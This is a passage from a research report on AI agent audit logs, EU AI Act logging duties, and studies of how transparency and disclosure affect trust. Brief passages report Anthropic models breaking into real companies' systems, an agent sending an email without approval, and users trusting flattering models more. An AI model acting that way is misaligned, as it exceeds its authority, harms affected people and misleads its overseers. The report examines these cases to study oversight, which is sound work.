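That estimate, however, is for complying with the Act, not for logging alone. Logging costs much less, since a million events would take about half a gigabyte of storage and less than a minute of computing time by Bindschaedler and colleagues' measurements. Most of the expense is probably staff time spent assessing risks, writing documents and reviewing the logs. The cost objection is therefore stronger against the documentation duties than against Article 12, and the simplified form for smaller companies partly addresses it.

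A more serious criticism is that companies treat compliance as box-ticking. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, describes how companies prepare for the rules on deployers. It reports that most mid-sized companies have a policy on how long to keep records, but many can't show that it covers the AI systems in question or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs. Some present an organisational chart as proof of human oversight. The article argues that real evidence would include a named reviewer, the events that require them to intervene, and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

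The wording of Article 12 makes this problem worse. A provider could log only the time of each email and the name of the tool, claim that this was enough for monitoring, and leave out the fields that would settle a dispute. Regulators could counter this by testing logs in use. For example, they could pick a rejected applicant at random and give the company a day to produce the decision, the approval and the versions of the model and prompt, which a company with only a policy document could not do.

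Writing technical details into law too early is also risky. OpenTelemetry has renamed and restructured its fields for agents several times, and a law that had copied an early version would now require obsolete records. Article 12 avoids this by specifying purposes rather than fields. However, this leaves providers unsure what will satisfy a regulator, and the EU's experience shows that waiting for standards also causes problems.

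The minimum list for biometric systems is a possible middle course, because it requires four kinds of information without prescribing a file format or field names. Technical changes are unlikely to make any of the four obsolete. A similar list for high-risk agents could cover who requested the action, who approved it and what they saw, which actions the software blocked, and which versions of the model and instructions were running. Lawmakers could also require that a hash of the log be deposited with an outside party at regular intervals. At the fee Bindschaedler and colleagues assumed, even hourly deposits would cost a tiny fraction of the Commission's estimate for a single system.

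## Whether inspectable agents earn trust

Even if a law requires the email company to keep logs, it can't make anyone trust the company's agent. Advocates of auditable design often promise that it will lead to trust. That promise could mean three things, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Transparency raises trust | People who see more of an agent's work report more trust in it, or rely on it more, than similar people who see less |
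| Transparency makes trust better calibrated | People who see more rely on the agent more when it is right and less when it is wrong |
| Transparency makes agents and their deployers more trustworthy | Agents do less harm, or deployers correct faults sooner, once there are records that outsiders can check |

Trust can rise without becoming better calibrated. Suppose an agent makes 100 yes-or-no recommendations, 80 of them right, and a manager accepts or rejects each one. The company tries two ways of displaying the agent's work.

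| | Right recommendations accepted | Wrong recommendations accepted | Total accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No display | 68 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 78 | 78 |
| Display A | 77 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 81 | 93 |
| Display B | 68 of 80 | 13 of 20 | 81 | 75 |

Display A helps the manager tell good advice from bad, while display B only makes bad advice more convincing. Both raise the number of accepted recommendations from 78 to 81, so a study that counted only acceptances would rate them equally.

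### What theories of trust predict

The idea of calibrated trust comes from research on autopilots and industrial controllers, which *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) brought together. The paper treats trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. One can occur without the other, for example when an operator trusts a machine but has no time to switch it on. Researchers therefore can't infer what people will do from a questionnaire about trust, or how much people trusted the machine from a count of what they did.

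Too much trust and too little can both cause harm. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty didn't step in when its automated navigation failed, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost the benefits. Besides calibration, Lee and See look at how finely trust tracks differences in a machine's ability, and whether people trust each of its functions separately. An employee with well-placed trust in the email agent might let it look up orders unsupervised but read every message before it goes out.

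They advise engineers to "design for appropriate trust not greater trust". They recommend showing operators a machine's past performance, how its performance depends on the situation, and its intermediate results in a form operators can understand. An activity log could supply much of this. The email company could use the log to show employees how often the policy check blocks the agent's drafts for each kind of request.

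In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, excerpts from her BBC lectures, O'Neill (2002) asks what evidence people need to place trust well. In her view, trust is valuable only when placed in those who deserve it. She points out that people make fine distinctions that a poll on whether they trust doctors would miss. Someone might trust a family doctor with a sore throat but not a heart attack. By this standard, openness is useful only if it gives people evidence they can assess. An engineer could assess a complete trace of the email agent's run, but the customer whose phone number the email disclosed probably could not.

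Ananny and Crawford (2018), in *Seeing without knowing*, question the assumption that seeing inside a system is enough to understand and govern it. An organisation can hide an important fact by releasing it with huge amounts of other material. Transparency also leaves individuals to find and interpret the information, and it may change nothing if those who see a fault have no power over those responsible. They add that little research confirms the common belief that transparency builds trust. They propose examining the people and institutions connected to a system as well as its inner workings. In the email case, that would include whoever designed the approval screen.

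None of these authors opposes disclosure, but their arguments give no reason to expect that more visibility will automatically make trust better placed. Experiments have since tested whether it does.

### An experiment with displayed reasoning

Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, tested whether showing a model's reasoning helps people decide when to overrule it. Their 752 online participants played hiring managers. Each studied ten past hiring decisions, then judged 40 candidates described by ratings from 1 to 5. For each candidate, they first decided alone, then saw the AI's recommendation and made a final decision. Each correct decision, initial or final, earned $0.075.

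For the first 20 candidates, the participant and the AI both had ratings for education and experience. For the other 20, the participant also had a rating for personality fit, which carried the most weight in the formula that determined the right answer. The researchers told participants that the AI did not have this rating. They set the weights so that the AI would be more accurate than people without the rating but less accurate than people with it.

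The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three groups. The first saw only a message that the AI was thinking, followed by its recommendation. The second also saw a paragraph of reasoning, and the third saw three paragraphs, each giving a different reason for the same recommendation.

| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI, without the personality rating | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
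| Agreement with the AI, with the personality rating | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy once participants had the rating | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

All three groups rightly relied less on the AI once they knew something it didn't. But agreement with the AI fell by only about 9 percentage points among people who saw its reasoning, compared with 11.5 points among those who didn't. Tripling the amount of reasoning made no significant difference to agreement.

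Seeing the AI's reasoning increased participants' trust without making it better calibrated. The reasoning contained nothing about personality fit, the factor that mattered most. Well-calibrated participants would have deferred to the AI mainly when education and experience were enough to decide, and they would have benefited from their extra knowledge at least as much as the group that saw no reasoning. Instead, participants who saw the reasoning agreed with the AI more often and benefited less from what they knew.

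The effect was modest, about one extra agreement in every 25 decisions. Chen and colleagues report that reasoning slightly improved accuracy when participants and the AI had the same information. The accuracy gain is measured from that starting point, so part of the difference between groups may reflect higher starting accuracy rather than worse final decisions.

Participants also saw a rewritten version of the model's reasoning, not the raw text. The researchers had a language model rewrite it so that every reason supported the recommendation, and told it to state the decision unambiguously in the brief version. Commercial products show similarly abbreviated reasoning, so the test is realistic, but a version that kept the model's doubts might have had a different effect. Chen and colleagues caution that the task was artificial, that participants couldn't question the AI, and that experts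 might respond differently.

The result suggests a risk in the email company's approval requests. An employee may have information the agent lacks, such as that the database has mixed up two customers with similar names before. If the request includes a fluent explanation of why the draft is correct, she may be less likely to act on that information.

### Transparency and trust across many studies

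*Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined 90 studies, mainly of AI that doesn't generate text, and found a correlation of about 0.20 between how explainable a system was and how much people trusted it. Squaring that figure suggests explainability accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust. Sixty of the studies measured trust with surveys and questionnaires, and the others used methods such as interviews and observation. The correlation doesn't show whether explanations caused the trust or whether the systems deserved it.

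Controlled experiments support the claim that transparency increases trust less often than uncontrolled observation does. *Atlas of Human-AI Interaction* (2025) maps claims extracted from research papers, including claims about how transparency affects trust. Of 103 claims based on uncontrolled observation, 94 (91%) reported an increase in trust. Of 14 claims from controlled experiments, eight (57%) reported an increase and six reported no effect. Several claims can come from one paper, so these counts don't estimate the true effect, but the view that transparency increases trust seems to rest largely on weaker evidence.

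Explanations can improve calibration if they give people a reason to doubt the AI as well as a reason to agree with it. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) asked people to solve 30 problems in a row with help from a simulated AI. Laypeople answered science questions and doctors diagnosed patients. After each problem, participants learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. The researchers measured reliance separately, by whether participants who had disagreed with the AI switched to its answer.

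Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% when it was higher. Both too much and too little trust were associated with worse decisions, although the researchers observed these levels of trust rather than assigning them.

The AI gave reasons for its answer when a participant's trust was low, and reasons the answer might be wrong when trust was high. Adapting the explanations this way reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38% and improved the accuracy of decisions by up to 20%. Forced pauses also made people less likely to accept wrong answers, but didn't help them accept right ones.

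A company would find the full method hard to copy, because it relied on people rating their trust after every problem. Srinivasan and Thomason couldn't reliably estimate trust from behaviour alone. But an approval screen can show evidence against an action, such as an earlier blocked draft, even if the employee's trust isn't measured.

### Telling people that AI did the work

A simpler form of transparency is to tell people that AI was involved, which many agents don't do by default. Schilke and Reimann (2025) found in *The transparency dilemma* that people trust someone less after that person discloses using AI. The result was consistent across 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. Schilke and Reimann attribute the loss of trust to a belief that using AI is less legitimate. Neither rewording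 the disclosure nor making it compulsory prevented the loss.

Results from other experiments are more varied. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust* (2026) measured news readers' trust with a questionnaire and by whether they chose to subscribe. Detailed disclosures lowered trust, but a one-line notice did not. Readers still said they preferred detailed disclosures or the option to request details. In advertising, according to *Uneven Use, Similar Trust* (2026), disclosure has raised trust in some cases and lowered it in others. The experiments that paper reviews took place in only three countries: the United States, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom.

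Disclosure can also help when people already suspect AI was involved. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) describes a study by Akpinar and colleagues of how readers judged research abstracts. Without a disclosure, readers speculated about who had written the text instead of judging its quality. A disclosure ended the speculation and made the text seem more trustworthy. Abstracts written by people and edited by AI were rated highest for clarity, and abstracts written entirely by AI were rated lowest for quality and trust.

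Lower trust isn't necessarily bad. If AI-written emails contain more errors, a recipient who learns that an agent wrote one should check it more carefully. But lower trust is justified only if it reflects the quality of the work, and it often doesn't. *LLM or Human* (2026) cites a study in which people rated AI-generated advertisements above human ones, but by a smaller margin once they knew which were which, even though the advertisements were the same.

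These findings give companies a reason to stay silent. Schilke and Reimann write in their account for the University of Arizona that people whose AI use is exposed lose even more trust than people who disclose it. If exposure reduces trust three times as much as disclosure does, a company that cares only about its reputation will stay silent unless it expects at least a one-in-three chance of exposure. Reliable logs and agent identifiers would raise that chance, so they could make disclosure the better choice, though nobody has tested whether they do.

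Disclosure currently depends mostly on good faith. In *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026), researchers asked academics about declaring AI use in their papers. Participants often saw disclosure as an "honour" system because nobody verified what authors declared. Some said they would keep their statements vague.

### Trusting an agent that acts

Most of this evidence concerns AI that gives advice or writes text. An agent that acts directly, for example by sending an email, gives its user less opportunity to reject a bad result. In *Assistant or Actor* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science students completed five tasks with OpenClaw. After each task, they rated the agent from 1 to 5 on single questions, including how successful it was, how much they trusted it, and whether they wanted it to ask before acting. These were the average ratings:

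| Task | Success | Trust | Wish for approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Recommend one of three internships | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which assignment file to submit | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The students trusted the agent less with the email than with most other tasks, and wanted far more control over how it handled the email. The researchers had classed the assignment check as the task with the highest stakes, but the students could verify the agent's choice before submitting anything, whereas they couldn't recall a sent email. All 20 complained that the agent had sent the email without asking, including one who acknowledged having told it to send the email once written.

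The students could see the agent's actions and reasoning in a chat window, and its file operations in a terminal. They were still uncomfortable about the email because they wanted a preview. Fifteen of the 20 asked for better previews before actions. A log helps someone find out what went wrong, but it comes too late for a user who wanted to decide whether the agent should act.

Pochampally and colleagues interpret the low trust as a reaction to the agent exceeding its authority, not to poor work. The students' comments support this, but they also rated the email as the least successful task, so poor quality may also have lowered their trust. The study had few participants, all from one university, and didn't vary how much of the agent's work they could see, so it shows where people want control over an agent but not whether transparency changes their trust. When Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues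 varied how people saw an agent's work, a clearer interface raised their confidence without meaningfully improving accuracy.

### Relying on a record that nobody reads

The customer whose phone number the email disclosed will probably never read the agent's log. She could still have a good reason to rely on it if someone competent can check it and would act on what they found. Lee and See similarly explain that people trust an engineer they have never met because engineers are educated and regulated. O'Neill observes that nearly everyone drinks tap water, although few people could test it.

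This kind of trust concerns an institution rather than a single action, so experiments on displayed reasoning provide little evidence about it. A business customer might sign a contract because an auditor had examined a sample of traces, without ever looking at one. An insurer would want records from many runs to estimate how often the agent causes losses, and would need good evidence about individual runs to settle claims. A regulator might accept the auditor's report and carry out its own inspections only in response to complaints.

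The customer can end up relying on the company's insurance, the insurer on the audit, and the auditor on the company's statement that nobody can alter the log. If the auditor never opens a log entry, all of them depend on a check that nobody carried out. O'Neill asks whether auditors are themselves trustworthy, and answers that no set of checks entirely removes the need to trust someone without a guarantee.

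Polls are a poor measure of institutional trust. O'Neill argues that people's actions are better evidence, provided they have a choice. By that test, a company trusts an audit if it moves its customer correspondence to an audited agent and would refuse an unaudited one. An employee whose manager requires her to use the agent gives no evidence of trust by using it, and neither does a customer who had no say in whether an agent would handle her data.

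### Do audit trails change what deployers do?

Audit trails could make a deployer behave better even if its customers know nothing about them. Suppose the email company can save €20,000 by skipping its privacy tests, but would lose €1 million if this came out. In purely financial terms, skipping them is worthwhile as long as the chance of exposure is below 2%. A log that outsiders can check makes exposure more likely, which gives the company more reason to test.

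No published study appears to show that audit trails for AI agents have this effect, or that they have changed customers' purchases, insurance terms or the outcome of disputes. Many papers assume the benefits. *TRiSM for Agentic AI* (Raza, Sapkota and colleagues, 2025) calls compliance auditing essential for trustworthy systems, but it is a conceptual survey and doesn't test the claim. Ojewale and colleagues left the question open for their own audit trail.

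One reason for the gap is what researchers choose to study. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 43 papers from two leading AI ethics conferences and found that this research often concentrates on technical properties such as robustness and pays too little attention to the social and institutional setting. Agents are also new, and the EU's logging duties haven't started, so researchers have had few chances to observe the effect of compulsory records.

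The closest evidence is indirect. The news readers' subscription choices resemble purchases, and fewer readers chose the publisher that disclosed most. But they saw a statement about AI use, not an audit. Anthropic built new live monitors after finding in its transcripts that its models had broken into real companies' systems. Here records clearly led to a change in conduct, but Anthropic chose to search its own transcripts and publish what it found, and a company with more to hide might not search.

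Experience in other fields suggests that audits can also make conduct worse. O'Neill describes how detailed targets and record-keeping spread through British public services before 2002. Police procedures for preparing cases became so demanding that officers could prepare fewer of them. Schools had reason to choose easier exams, and hospitals to favour treatments that shortened waiting lists. Officials had promised accountability to the public, but staff answered mainly to regulators and funders.

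O'Neill also argues that public trust didn't recover during these years, but her evidence is the polling she otherwise doubts. Her examples of distorted work are more persuasive, and companies that run agents face similar temptations. If a contract rewarded the email company for a low rate of blocked drafts, the company could lower the rate by weakening the policy check. It could also raise its action coverage rate, if that were rewarded, by counting fewer kinds of action as relevant.

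Better evidence wouldn't be hard to collect. Researchers could give mock arbitrators the disputed email with either the company's two-entry log or a full audit trail, and compare how often they reach the right finding with each. Insurers could compare claims from companies with and without outside audits, though careful companies may be more likely to buy audits. The EU's rules will allow another comparison from December 2027, when new recruitment agents will need logs but many older ones will be exempt. Providers can launch early to gain the exemption, so researchers would have to account for differences between the two groups.

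### Reassurance without information

Visible logging may reassure people even if they learn nothing from it. Lee and See cite studies in which people found websites more credible when the sites listed a physical address, and more trustworthy when they used cool colours and a balanced layout. None of these features is obviously linked to how well a system works. A scrolling list of an agent's actions could similarly reassure someone who doesn't read it. The experiment with hiring managers suggests that even reading an explanation can make people defer too much.

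*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites research in which users preferred more flattering models to less flattering ones and trusted them more. The paper warns that interactions people find satisfying can weaken the scepticism that oversight requires.

Records of human oversight can mislead in a similar way. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports interviews with people about how they supervise agents. Some said they approved actions or repeatedly asked for fixes while paying attention only to whether the final result worked. The paper concludes that the amount of interaction isn't evidence of effective oversight. For example, a log showing that an employee approved 500 emails might impress a customer even if the employee had read none of them.

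The reply to this objection is that a verifiable record, unlike a display, gives people who distrust the company a way to prove it wrong. This works even though most customers never look, because one competent critic who finds a missing draft can tell the others. A company that wanted only to reassure people would have little reason to deposit hashes of its log with an outsider, since the hashes make it harder to change its account of events later.

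This reply depends on such a critic existing. Kemper and Kolkman (2019) argue in *Transparent to whom* that algorithms can't be held accountable without a critical audience. The critic also needs access to the log entries, the freedom to publish, and someone with the power to act on the findings. METR had much of this when it reviewed Anthropic, and it criticised the company's monitoring. An ordinary business agent's log may have no outside reader. Customers would then learn no more from it than from a display, even though it could be verified in principle.

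The experiments support the objection where it concerns what users see on a screen. The reply is sound in principle, but it rests on a few cases in which outsiders had unusual access. A customer can tell which applies by asking who outside the company has checked the record, whether those people chose which entries to check, and what faults they found. A company's assurance that it logs every action doesn't provide this information.

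Publishing an agent's faults may reduce trust in the company somewhat at first, but it can help people rely on the agent correctly. Lee and See review research which found that a small, unpredictable fault can damage trust more than a large but constant one. People also continue to use faulty automation when they know about the fault in advance and can work around it. For example, an employee who knows that the policy check misses phone numbers spelled out in words can look for them before she approves a draft.
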